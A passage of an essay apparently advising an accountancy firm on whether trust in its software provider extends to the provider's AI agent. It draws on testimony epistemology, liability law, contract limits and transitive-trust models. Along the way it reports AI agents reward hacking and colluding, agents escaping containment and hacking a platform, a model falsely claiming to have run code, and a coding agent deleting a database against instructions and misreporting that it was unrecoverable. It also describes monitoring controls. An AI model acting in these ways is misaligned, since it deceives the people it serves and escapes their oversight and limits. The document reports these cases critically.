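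The number of people who recommend an agent is less useful evidence than it looks. Goldman points out that if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru tells them, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own word. Software resellers and consultants are often in this position. If ten of them recommend the agent after reading the same white paper from the provider, the firm has still heard only from the provider. Reports from three accountancy firms that tried the agent separately would be better evidence than all ten recommendations, particularly if their files are similarly disorganised.

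One way a novice can easily find out what qualified people think of an expert is to look up degrees, accreditations and, for software, certificates and outside audits. The strength of this evidence depends on what the auditor examined, which may have been the provider's data security and not the agent's behaviour.

The accountants can judge interests and biases more easily than anything technical. They know the provider earns money from the agent. They should also consider that the rival warning them against it has its own agent, and that the researcher may sell security advice. If everyone on both sides is selling something, the firm should lower its confidence in all of them, but it can't use their interests to decide whom to believe.

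Goldman thinks past records may be the novice's best evidence, because a novice can often check an expert's prediction without being able to make it. Someone who knows no astronomy can't work out when the next solar eclipse will be, but can go outside at the predicted time and look up. The accountants can check the provider's predictions in the same way if they are specific enough. By the end of the month, they could test the claim that "fewer than one reminder in 200 will go to the wrong client", but not the claim that the agent is "safe and reliable". Until the agent has a record of its own, the firm has little of the evidence that Goldman rates highest.

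### Reasons for doubt, and what a reputation is worth

A provider has a commercial interest in calling its agent safe and reliable, so it would probably do so whether or not the claim was true. The claim may still be true, but a statement is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to make it if it were false. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of every 100 providers with a reliable agent call it "safe and reliable", and so do 90 of every 100 with an unreliable one. A customer who thought there was a 50% chance that the agent was reliable should raise that to about 51% after reading the claim.

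A provider can also mislead customers without saying anything false. It may report that users accept 94% of the agent's drafts, but leave out how many of those users read them. The economist Paul Milgrom gave buyers a rule for this in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). If a seller could easily disclose and prove a fact but stays silent, a sceptical buyer should assume the worst, because a seller with good news would have shared it. This rule is probably too harsh for AI agents, since the provider may be silent because it never measured the fact, though that is hardly reassuring either.

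Vague claims are harder to assess because nothing could show them to be false. In 2000 a US appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was, by itself, puffery, a general boast that no reasonable customer would treat as a statement of fact. "Safe and reliable" has much the same problem until the provider specifies which tasks the claim covers, how often the agent fails at them and who checked.

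A defender of inherited trust can reply that a company with a good name has a lot to lose by lying. Hume made a similar point about individuals, who are more believable because they feel shame when caught in a falsehood. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), by the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, argues that a firm that charges a bit more for dependable quality loses future profit if it cheats and its customers leave. The accountants' provider would be foolish to risk ten years of subscriptions from millions of customers to exaggerate one feature.

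This argument gives the firm good reason to believe most of what its provider tells it about storage and backups. But it depends on customers discovering false claims and then leaving. If the agent wrongly chases a client who had already sent their papers, the client may be annoyed with the accountants and never mention it. If the firm does find out, it still has ten years of files on the platform and would face a very bad month moving them. Customers also can't disprove a claim that is too vague to be false. And a provider's concern for its reputation discourages lying but doesn't prevent honest mistakes.

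A provider's word is much better evidence when the claim is specific. Suppose 40 of every 100 providers with a reliable agent would publish an error rate for a named task that customers could check, but only 5 of every 100 with an unreliable agent would risk it. A customer who initially thought the agent was 50% likely to be reliable should raise that to about 89% after seeing the provider publish such a rate. A provider that also accepts responsibility for errors has even more to lose by exaggerating. Customers can therefore have good reason to believe a company's published error rate and almost none to believe its slogan, even though its reputation is the same in both cases.

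### When the provider warns about its own kind of product

Microsoft told its customers something very different in October 2026, when Hayete Gallot, the executive vice-president in charge of Microsoft Security, wrote on the company's blog that "frontier models, regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted". Frontier models are the most capable AI models available, including the ones in Microsoft's own agents.

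Gallot attributes the risk to how models are trained, not to malice. Firoz (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI agents could pose insider security risks to businesses*, quotes her giving two reasons. The first is that training rewards models for getting results, which often leads to reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what anyone wanted. The second is that developers don't optimise models for an organisation's norms or for good judgement. She added that agents may "collaborate and collude" with other agents to reach their objectives, a line also quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft warns AI agents "can't be trusted" despite investing billions*.

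On the same day, 19 October, Microsoft announced products for dealing with the problem in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026). *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes one of them, a risk score that rises when an agent's behaviour drifts from what its user intended. As the score rises, the agent can lose the power to change anything, then need a person's approval for important actions, and finally be shut down. A team of "Guardian Agents" investigates suspicious behaviour and can contain it without waiting for a person. Not all of this was ready to use, and Cornelißen (2026), in the German article *Microsoft*, says the features are at very different stages of maturity.

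People usually give extra weight to a statement that hurts the speaker. US courts do too. They generally exclude second-hand statements, but make an exception for one so contrary to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. A warning not to trust AI models, from a company that has invested billions in AI, looks like a good example.

But the warning serves some of Microsoft's own interests. Microsoft sells the remedy and competes with the companies that make the models for influence over corporate customers. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that in July 2026 Nadella warned businesses that they were paying twice for models like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, amid wider complaints that the AI labs were gaining too much access to their customers' sensitive data. Sofi wrote in ProMarket that the advice in Nadella's June essay to make switching between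 models easy was correct, but would steer spending towards Microsoft's cloud business, which benefits whichever model wins.

In *Microsoft warns customers not to trust the AI it sells*, the consultant Mark Neely (2026) argues that customers should discount a warning from a company that sells the fix. He thinks they should still take it seriously, because companies rarely criticize systems on which they have billions at stake unless they believe what they are saying. That reason is weaker than it sounds. Microsoft sells its agent-monitoring product in a package, Microsoft 365 E7, that also includes its Copilot assistant, so a customer alarmed by Gallot's post can buy both together and need not cancel anything. Microsoft also had little to lose from the concession by October, because customers had other reasons to worry. Windows Central cites an incident in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents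 escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

American law has a useful rule for mixed statements like this one. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court considered the confession of a man caught with cocaine in his car, who admitted carrying it but told police it belonged to someone else. The court held that the exception for statements against interest covers only the parts that incriminate the speaker. People who confess often mix in something that helps them, such as putting most of the blame on another person.

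Gallot's post can be divided in the same way. The part that damages Microsoft is the claim that agents are unpredictable wherever their models come from, because it applies to Microsoft's own products. Riley notes that the 60 kinds of agent Microsoft's tools can now detect on employees' computers include GitHub Copilot, from a Microsoft subsidiary. The accountants should believe this claim, and they don't need to rely on Microsoft's word alone. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from RUSI, a British defence think tank with no agent-monitoring software to sell, had already warned that AI systems could in principle do anything a treacherous employee does, from fraud to sabotage.

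Microsoft's claim that its new tools will keep agents under control is an ordinary sales claim, and the admission made alongside it doesn't make it more credible. Microsoft's advertising even appeals to customers' existing trust, promising oversight of agents "using the infrastructure you already have and trust". Guardian Agents are themselves AI agents, so the firm would need the same evidence about them as about the agents they watch. Nine days before the launch, Nadella warned in his essay that using one opaque model to watch another can produce "nested black boxes". He wants the controls on a model's access and actions to sit outside the model. Some of the new products, such as permissions that expire when a task ends, fit that description better than the Guardian Agents do.

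The warning is also nearly as vague as the slogan it undercuts. "Cannot be trusted" gives no failure rate and doesn't distinguish finding a file from emailing a client. Read with Nadella's essay, it seems to mean that nobody should depend on a model's good behaviour without separate limits on what it can do. That could be true even if agents did most office jobs well. It is also consistent with Microsoft's more reassuring publications, because a company can review a model carefully and still be unable to vouch for what it will do. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), for example, describes stronger reviews before release and requirements that apply across all its models and products.

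Burge's default allows people to accept what others tell them until they have a stronger reason not to. The statement by Microsoft's own head of security gives the company's customers that reason. Nadella, its chief executive, also writes that a model provider's assurances "do not relieve us of that responsibility" for what AI does on our behalf. A partner who still wants to rely on the product page's phrase "safe and reliable" would have to give it more weight than what the chief executive has written.

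## Does the provider stand behind what its agent says and does?

The accountants have the agent's own messages as well as the provider's statements about the agent. When the agent sends the message "The invoice has been paid", an employee has to decide whether to stop chasing the client. If the provider's account manager had said this on the phone, the provider would be vouching for it. It is less clear who is vouching for it when it comes from the agent.

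### What a speaker takes on by telling somebody something

The debate about whether hearers need independent reasons to believe a speaker mostly treats a statement as evidence, which defenders of the assurance view think is incomplete. Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) argues that a speaker who tells you something openly takes responsibility for its truth, which gives you a different kind of reason to believe it. Seeing a colleague put on a raincoat gives you evidence that it's raining, but you can't complain if she was only trying it on, whereas you can complain if she tells you it's raining and it isn't.

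Hinchman (2005) argues in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* that telling someone something invites them to trust you. If a woman tells a man that it's noon and he doesn't take this as a reason to believe it, he slights her. A passer-by who overhears her and isn't convinced doesn't slight her, because she wasn't speaking to him. The man can also demand that she back up what she told him. But he doesn't slight her if he saw her bang her watch against a lamp-post and doubts only the watch. An accountant who trusts the provider but doubts its agent's message is in much the same position, and needn't feel rude.

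Jennifer Lackey, who gave the earlier example of the creationist schoolteacher, objects that an eavesdropper has as much reason to believe a statement as the person addressed, because the words and the speaker's reliability are the same for both. Moran can accept part of this, since he thinks background conditions determine whether an assurance gives the hearer a good reason or a bad one. Lackey is probably right about belief, since a statement that the speaker is in no position to make is no more likely to be true because the speaker sincerely accepts responsibility for it. But a firm that has lost money also cares who is accountable for the loss.

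On Katherine Hawley's account, we trust people when we rely on them to meet their commitments, and distrust them when we think they have a commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. Where there is no commitment, neither trust nor distrust applies. We rely on a shelf to hold books, to use an example from Tallant's *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, but we don't think the shelf has made a commitment. So if the provider never committed to its agent being right about invoices, the firm can double-check every invoice without distrusting the provider.

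Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups. Bennett argues in *Trusting groups* that it can, because groups also have commitments and are able to act on them. A software company fits Bennett's account fairly easily, since its lawyers have written down many of its commitments. Hawley also thought that trustworthy people avoid making commitments they can't meet. By that standard, a provider that declines to vouch for its agent's bookkeeping may be behaving better than one that vouches for everything.

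### A reading, a statement, or somebody else's word

Perhaps an agent's message "The invoice has been paid" is only an instrument reading, like the number on a thermometer. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) discusses two philosophers who treat machine output this way. Ernest Sosa doesn't think this puts machines below people, because in his view we learn from testimony much as we learn from instruments, by relying on something that regularly indicates the truth. Sanford Goldberg separates testimony from instrument readings. He argues that someone who believes a thermometer is only as justified as their own grounds for relying on it, such as its track record or their reasons for trusting the manufacturer.

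Goldberg's list supports inherited trust because it includes the maker's reputation. But nobody can check an agent against every client's habits the way a thermometer maker can check every unit against known temperatures before it leaves the factory. Freiman and Miller add that no instrument is simply reliable. Even the standard second is a weighted average of several imperfect atomic clocks that people keep recalibrating. A maker's assurance is also general. When a father reads 38.2°C on his daughter's thermometer, the makers may have vouched for the thermometer, but not for that reading. Likewise, the provider's engineers may have good grounds for confidence in their agent, but none of them has looked at this invoice.

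Freiman and Miller think some machine output is closer to testimony. When an airport computer announces a gate change, passengers learn about it just as they would from an employee reading out the same words. Freiman and Miller call such output "quasi-testimony". To qualify, it must come from a machine designed to produce output that resembles testimony, and it must conform to a norm like the one that would govern a person's statement in the same setting. People can also be insincere through a machine. An engineer told Freiman and Miller that when callers hear a recording say they are third in the queue, the number may have been chosen to stop them hanging up.

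The airport is a poor model for the accountants' agent, though, because somebody at the airport decided in advance which sentences the system could produce and when. Nobody at the provider wrote "The invoice has been paid", and the model might produce it after reading an email in which the client only promised to pay. Freiman (2024) later proposed a looser category for conversational systems, "AI-testimony", with three conditions: the output makes a claim, no other person is directly involved in generating or delivering it, and it comes across like a human's claim. A false message about an invoice can meet all three, so the label doesn't help anyone decide whether to believe such a message.

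*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) is more useful on that point, although it is mainly about AI systems' reports of their inner states. It argues that people who already act on AI output have granted it some standing as a source, and should assess it by the procedures they apply to testimony generally. An accountant would ask a new colleague how they knew an invoice had been paid. With an agent, the accountant would likewise check whether it had read the bank feed or somebody's email.

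Other philosophers hold that trust in an AI system is really trust in people. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that AI can be reliable but cannot be trusted, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) treats "trusting AI" as a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's output can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. They borrow the philosopher Robert Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. An observer can learn from the parrot, but the parrot hasn't claimed anything, so the observer has to answer for the conclusion. We seldom notice this with machines because somebody has nearly always vouched for them already. That person needn't understand how the machine works inside. It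 may be enough that they have a record of sound judgement and have watched the machine work over time.

In practice, this view is probably the most demanding one for inherited trust, even though it makes trust in the people behind the agent the only kind there is. It requires that someone at the provider has vouched for this kind of output and was in a position to do so. Sparrow and Flenady warn that we sometimes hold people responsible for a machine's claims that they never vouched for and perhaps couldn't have. An accountant who assumes the provider stands behind every message from its agent may be doing this.

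Several recent papers dispute parts of this view. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) accept that people can use AI systems to make assertions on their behalf, as a company might through a spokesperson. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, replies that treating the owner as the real speaker doesn't fit how we talk with chatbots. When an assistant gets a film's starting time wrong, the user complains to the assistant, which apologises and promises to be more careful. Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we should broaden our idea of responsibility to include them.

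The accountants can't recover anything from a chatbot, though Löhr may well be right about how people talk. The chatbot's apology doesn't help either. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) observe in *Chatbot apologies* that apologies serve to take responsibility and repair trust, whereas a chatbot's apology has only the linguistic form of one.

Some work disputes the view that AI can't be trusted at all. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that people can appropriately trust an AI system nobody can explain if they have a sound inductive basis, roughly a good enough record of past results. *Trust in Medical AI* (2025) suggests recognising trust between people and AI as a separate kind, which shares a core with trust between people. If these papers are right, the accountants may one day trust the agent itself, but they would first need a record of the agent's results and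 couldn't rely on the provider's name instead.

None of these views implies that a provider with a good reputation stands behind its agent's statement about a particular invoice. The provider is responsible for such statements only if it has accepted that responsibility or a court has imposed it.

### When a chatbot's answer binds a company

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. Its answer was that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied within the week and didn't get the refund.

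Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. Rivers found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

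A German appeal court has since reached a similar result. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a case against two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, who run a beauty-treatment company. A consumer organisation complained that the company's chatbot had falsely presented them as specialists in fields such as plastic and aesthetic surgery. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, held the doctors responsible whatever data the chatbot had used, and banned the claims. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

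A 2025 California law, AB 316, also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. Lawmakers and courts can reject this defense without treating AI systems as legal persons. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can give legal effect to what an AI system does, and even treat its conduct as intentional for particular purposes, while leaving responsibility with people.

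Air Canada and the two doctors were businesses using a chatbot to deal with their own customers, not software providers, so their cases don't show that providers now have to stand behind their agents. The accountancy firm is in the same position as those businesses when its agent emails clients. If the agent tells a client that there's no penalty for filing late, the client will hold the firm to it. DLA Piper warns that such businesses may not be able to argue that a developer or vendor is solely responsible.

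The provider may occasionally have to answer to outsiders too. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant's discrimination claim against Workday, a provider of recruitment software, to go ahead in *Mobley v. Workday*, on the theory that employers had delegated the screening of applicants to it. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

The closest parallel to Moffatt's case in the accountants' dealings with their provider is a false message to the firm itself, such as the one about the invoice. Even there, Moffatt's win is a limited guide, because it was a consumer's small claim and other courts don't have to follow the decision. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms, and failed partly because it never gave the tribunal a copy of them, a mistake the accountants' provider would presumably avoid.

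### What the contracts cover

Aaronson and Moreno (2026) describe a patchwork of trade agreements, national rules, voluntary principles and each developer's own terms of use that governs the relationship between AI developers and users. For a business customer complaining about a misdirected email, the terms of use usually matter most.

Providers' contracts offer much less assurance than their advertising. Salesforce, which sells customer databases and agents that work with them, calls trust its number one value. In 2025 its standard subscription agreement generally limited its liability to what the customer had paid for the service over the previous twelve months. Microsoft's standard agreement for business customers had a similar limit and excluded lost revenue. In its terms for individual users, OpenAI capped its liability at the greater of twelve months' fees or $100 and told users not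 to treat output as a sole source of truth. Microsoft's October 2025 terms for the consumer version of Copilot said it was "for entertainment purposes only", wording the company later said was left over from the product's early days in its search engine.

Suppose the accountants pay £25 a month for each of forty employees. A liability limit of twelve months' fees comes to £12,000. If the agent sends one client's tax papers to a competitor and the client sues for £60,000, the firm or its insurer would have to pay at least £48,000, even if the provider accepts blame and pays the full £12,000.

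Limits like these are normal for business software and were probably in the firm's contract long before it started using the agent. They cause less trouble when the main risk is a morning's outage. The agent can do much more damage in that time, and the limits don't rise when it is given permission to send email.

Providers do accept more risk over copyright. Since 2023 Microsoft has promised to defend business customers, and pay any judgment, if someone sues them for copyright infringement over what its Copilot products generate, provided they left the built-in filters on. Google and OpenAI made similar promises the same year. Copyright suits against individual customers are rare, and the provider has lawyers and filters to deal with them. Whether the agent reminds the right Mr Hughes depends on the customer's own files, so it isn't surprising that providers are less willing to cover that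 risk.

Protection for purchases has a gap too. US federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, but "unauthorised" means use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. An office manager who tells an agent to order paper has given it some authority. If it orders forty boxes instead of four, the bank may reasonably reply that this isn't fraud. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, also allows an electronic agent to form a binding contract that no human has reviewed, so the office manager may have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

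A customer who has read the provider's terms still needs to know whether they apply, because plugins may come from other companies with their own terms, while the agent presents everything in one voice. In *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026) interviewed five older people who were learning to use a voice assistant and found that they had difficulty telling its built-in functions from third-party apps. The sample is tiny, but office workers with a dozen plugins may find it nearly as hard.

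### Does liability make trust reasonable?

One can reasonably argue that it does. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political scientist Russell Hardin proposed that to trust someone is to think it is in their interest to take your interests seriously, typically because they want the relationship to continue. Liability gives a provider another reason to take its customers' interests seriously, because it has to pay when they lose. In *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025), Mo, Kang and colleagues similarly claim that parties who bear more responsibility will work harder to manage risks, but they don't test this.

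The argument is sound, but its force depends on how much of the customer's loss the provider has to bear. In an invented example, each of the agent's errors costs a customer £1,000. Customers notice half of the errors and can prove that the agent was at fault in half of those, and the contract lets them recover a fifth of the loss they prove. The provider then expects to pay 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × £1,000, or £50 per error. If preventing an error costs the provider £200, liability alone gives it no reason to do so, although the customer would gladly have paid that much. Because these fractions multiply, a right to sue can look impressive and still have little effect.

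Some errors do pass this test. If the agent pays a supplier twice, the bank statement shows the duplicate, the activity log shows what made the payment, and money can make up the loss. A provider that had agreed to cover duplicate payments would have a strong reason to prevent them.

Some errors are hard to detect, trace or compensate for. The firm may never learn that the agent wrongly chased a client. When a payroll file reaches the wrong person, the cause might be the model, a plugin or a folder the firm left open, and each party can plausibly blame another. No payment can make a leaked medical history private again. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026), cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he would love a personal agent's help but doesn't trust the ones on the market with his email, bank details or health records.

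Even full compensation wouldn't entitle the firm to believe the agent, just as fire insurance gives it no extra reason to think its office won't burn down. A promise to refund bad purchases can make it sensible to let an agent order the paper, whether or not the agent is any good at it. But no promise of compensation affects whether the accountants' client paid the invoice in March. In Moffatt's case, the tribunal found it reasonable to rely on the chatbot, and damages more or less gave Moffatt the fare that the chatbot had described. But the chatbot was still wrong, and Moffatt waited fifteen months for the money.

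A provider's liability for its agent's mistakes is evidence that the agent is reliable mainly when the provider accepts it voluntarily. Few providers with an unreliable agent would risk offering £500 for every misdirected reminder, or publishing an error rate that others could check. Liability imposed by a court or a statute applies to careful and careless providers alike, so a customer can't infer from it which kind they have.

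### When the agent reports on its own work

An error is hardest to detect when the customer relies on the agent's own account of what it did. The model that did the work also wrote the report, so if it missed a step, it may not mention it, or may describe the step as done. "I've sent all 37 reminders and updated the records" reads like a colleague's report even if some reminders were never sent.

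Agents sometimes give false accounts of what they have done. In April 2025 the research group Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 model that had no way to run code. The model repeatedly claimed to have run code anyway, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT, and when challenged it often made up further explanations. In July that year the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. The agent deleted his live database despite instructions to change nothing, then told him the data couldn't be restored. He tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised publicly and offered a refund. Replit stood behind its agent quite well, but Lemkin would have lost his data if he had believed what the agent told him.

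Developers have tried to make their models less deceptive. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses on typical ChatGPT traffic were deceptive, compared with 4.8% for o3. It counted false claims of having finished work as deceptive. The drop from o3 is a large improvement, and models have changed since. An office agent may not have the same rate, but at 2.1%, forty accountants who each received ten reports a day would get about eight misleading ones daily between them.

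The accountants often have better evidence in the Sent folder, where ordinary software lists the messages that were sent, whatever the agent reports. The list is an instrument reading in Goldberg's sense, and the firm has seen the provider's email work for ten years, so its trust in the provider is well earned here. If the agent reports 37 reminders and the folder shows 31, the accountants should rely on the folder's count. The folder can't show whether all 31 clients should have been sent a reminder, and to check the invoice the accountants will have to look at the bank statement.

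## If I trust the provider and the provider trusts the agent, should I trust the agent?

The accountancy partner also argues that the firm should trust the agent because the firm trusts its provider and the provider trusts the agent. The partner infers the provider's trust from the fact that it has built the agent into its main product and lets its own staff use it.

Your trust in the provider gives you reason to trust the agent if trust is transitive, meaning that if A trusts B and B trusts C, A has reason to trust C. Some relations, such as being taller than someone, are transitive, but friendship isn't. People who design trust scores for online networks often treat trust as transitive. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) describes it as passing from one connection to the next with some loss. That may be good enough for ranking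 sellers on an auction site, but a customer deciding whether to trust a single agent needs to know when trust doesn't carry over.

### Why trust doesn't pass along automatically

In an example from the computer scientist Bruce Christianson, Bob trusts Carol to service his car, and Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage. He recommends Carol, whose work for him has been excellent. But Carol has been taking special care because she fancies Bob, and Alice gets a worse deal. Bob's recommendation misled Alice even though he was honest with her and had good reason to trust Carol.

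Providers get special treatment for more ordinary reasons. A provider's staff may use the agent on well-organized files, with the engineers who built it nearby to help. If another company supplies the model, that company will presumably respond to the provider faster than to a forty-person firm.

Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, also tries to prove formally that trust is transitive. He models trust as a rule for forming beliefs, in which Alice trusts Bob about something if, when she believes that Bob says it, she believes it herself. Suppose Alice trusts Bob, Bob trusts Carol, and Carol tells Alice something. Alice reasons that Bob would believe it if he knew what Carol had said, because he trusts Carol. Alice trusts Bob's judgement, so she should believe it too.

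The proof never uses Bob's honesty, so it would work just as well if Bob were a liar. Christianson gives a counterexample. Carol keeps the back-up copy of Bob's digital key, and she is about to be shut down while Bob is offline. She can broadcast the key, so that Bob will still have it, or destroy it, so that nobody else can get it. Bob has told Carol which he prefers, but Alice doesn't know. Carol asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain number. Bob will take this to mean that Carol has destroyed the key, while Alice thinks she is delivering it. Alice now believes something false, although Bob hasn't betrayed her trust, because he never told her anything. She wrongly assumed that Carol's words would mean the same to Bob as to her.

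The accountants could make this mistake with a status label. Suppose the agent marks a batch of reminders "completed". The provider's engineers trust the label because they know it means only that the agent reached the end of its instructions without an error. The accountants take it to mean that the right clients received their reminders.

Trust also depends on what people think they are dealing with. Christianson points out that Alice may trust someone under one name and distrust them under another if she doesn't know that both names belong to the same person. Similarly, an accountant who would never trust a certain company's chatbot with client files may trust the provider's agent with them, unaware that it runs on that company's model.

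Alice can still decide to trust Carol after talking to Bob. The objection is to trust that spreads without her decision. *Why isn't trust transitive?* (Christianson and Harbison, 1997) calls this "unintensional transitivity", where Bob can add to the things Alice trusts without her consent, and sometimes without her knowledge. Trust creates risk, so if the provider could choose whom the firm trusts, the firm would have no control over its risks. A provider comes close to doing this when it switches on another company's models by default.

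### When a recommendation can carry trust

Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Transitivity in Trust*, start from the premise that people trust each other to do particular things. You may trust your doctor a great deal on medical matters and know that she trusts a certain mechanic. Whether you should trust the mechanic depends on whether she is a good judge of mechanics. If garages frequently swindle her, her recommendation is worth little, however good she is at medicine.

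The doctor example mixes functional trust, which is trusting someone to do a task, with referral trust, which is trusting someone to judge who else can do it. McLaughlin, Briscoe and Malone (2010), in *Digital Identity in The Absence of Authorities*, explain that referral trust can pass along a chain as long as the last link is functional trust. So if you trust your doctor's judgement of mechanics, and she trusts this mechanic to fix cars, you have some reason to trust the mechanic to fix yours. The task has to stay the same along the chain. Her experience of the mechanic's work on brakes is weak evidence about the mechanic's paint jobs.

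After ten years with their provider, the accountants have functional trust in it to store files and deliver email. The partner's argument depends on referral trust, which here means trusting the provider to judge agents that write to clients. Falcone and Castelfranchi think it is reasonable, though not certain, to infer that someone skilled at a task can also judge others at the same task. A good conference organiser, for example, can probably recognise another. But running an email service is a different task from chasing clients for their year-end papers, so the firm can't rely even on that inference.

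The partner also assumes that the provider trusts the agent. Falcone and Castelfranchi note that you trust the mechanic because you believe the doctor does, even if you are wrong about her. A provider may release an agent without trusting it, because it expects the agent to make money or because a rival has one. Microsoft, for example, sells agents built on the kind of models its own head of security has warned against trusting.

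Even a provider that trusts its agent may have lower standards than its customer. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat trust as a matter of degree, with a threshold above which a person is willing to rely on someone. If the agent handles 97 reminders in 100 correctly, the provider may consider it good enough to release. A firm that sends reminders to 300 clients can expect about nine mistakes, which may be too many for it to rely on the agent.

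Motives also affect whether trust carries over. A plumber who does good work for your neighbour for money will probably do the same for you, but you can't expect that if he did it out of friendship. This is the most encouraging condition for the accountants, since software doesn't have favourites and the companies behind it work for anyone who pays, though some customers pay much more than others.

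Trust is harder to judge when someone you trust gives part of the job to somebody else. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's example, John trusts Mary to organise a scientific meeting, and she asks Peter to handle registration. John may be right to trust the arrangement, because Mary can step in if Peter makes a mistake. That doesn't mean John should hire Peter to run registration without her. Similarly, a provider may be right to use a certain model in its agent because the provider's software checks recipients before any email is sent. A customer who connects the same model directly to their client database loses that check.

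Trust is transitive in one kind of chain. Christianson mentions a notion called Trust*, in which each party guarantees the next one's performance and pays if that party fails. The firm then needs to trust only the provider to pay, and it doesn't matter much whom the provider relies on. Few providers offer such a guarantee, as the liability limits in software contracts show.

### Putting numbers on a chain

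Suppose the firm's trust in the provider as a judge of agents is 80%, and the provider's trust in the agent is 70%. Many older models multiply these values to get the firm's trust in the agent, which gives 56%. But that figure doesn't show whether there is strong evidence that the agent is mediocre or hardly any evidence about it.

Subjective logic, introduced by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (2001), distinguishes those two situations. An opinion about a statement has three parts, belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which add up to 1. Plentiful, evenly balanced evidence gives an opinion near (0.5, 0.5, 0), while no evidence gives (0, 0, 1). Jøsang's *Subjective Logic* (2016) adds a base rate (a), which is how likely the statement would be without any particular evidence. The expected value, roughly the probability one should act on,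 is b + a × u, so uncertainty counts in the statement's favour only in proportion to the base rate.

Let the statement be "the agent will handle our client reminders properly". The firm's opinion of the provider as a judge of agents is (0.80, 0.05, 0.15), and the provider's opinion of the agent is (0.70, 0.10, 0.20). The numbers are invented. To work out what the firm should think of the agent, the standard rule "discounts" the provider's opinion, using a subscript 1 for the firm's opinion of the provider and 2 for the provider's opinion of the agent:

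- b = b₁ × b₂ = 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56
- d = b₁ × d₂ = 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08
- u = d₁ + u₁ + b₁ × u₂ = 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.36

The firm adopts the provider's opinion only to the extent that it believes the provider is a good judge, and treats the rest as uncertainty.

Suppose the provider hasn't tested the agent's model itself and relies on the model developer. Its opinion of the developer is the same as the firm's opinion of the provider, (0.80, 0.05, 0.15). The developer, rather than the provider, now holds the opinion (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) of the agent. Applying the rule again gives the firm the opinion (0.448, 0.064, 0.488) of the agent.

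| Opinion of the agent | b | d | u | Expected value, a = 0.5 | Expected value, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held by whoever tested it | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Reaching the firm through one company | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Reaching the firm through two companies | 0.448 | 0.064 | 0.488 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Disbelief falls along with belief as the chain gets longer, so the firm has less reason to think the agent is either good or bad. By the last row, nearly half of the firm's opinion is uncertainty.

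The base rate matters more as the chain gets longer. A base rate of 0.5 gives an untested agent an even chance of being able to do the job, while 0.2 gives it a one-in-five chance. Using 0.2 instead of 0.5 lowers the expected value by 0.06 for someone who tested the agent, and by about 0.15 when there are two companies in between. The firm would then do better to find out how similar agents usually perform in offices like its own than to worry about the provider's exact opinion.

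A very optimistic base rate makes the agent seem slightly better the less the firm knows about it. If a is 0.9, the expected value is 0.880 for whoever tested the agent, 0.884 through one company and 0.887 through two. The expected value rises because the firm relies more on the base rate when it knows less. A customer should therefore look at the uncertainty as well as the expected value.

### Are the numbers arbitrary?

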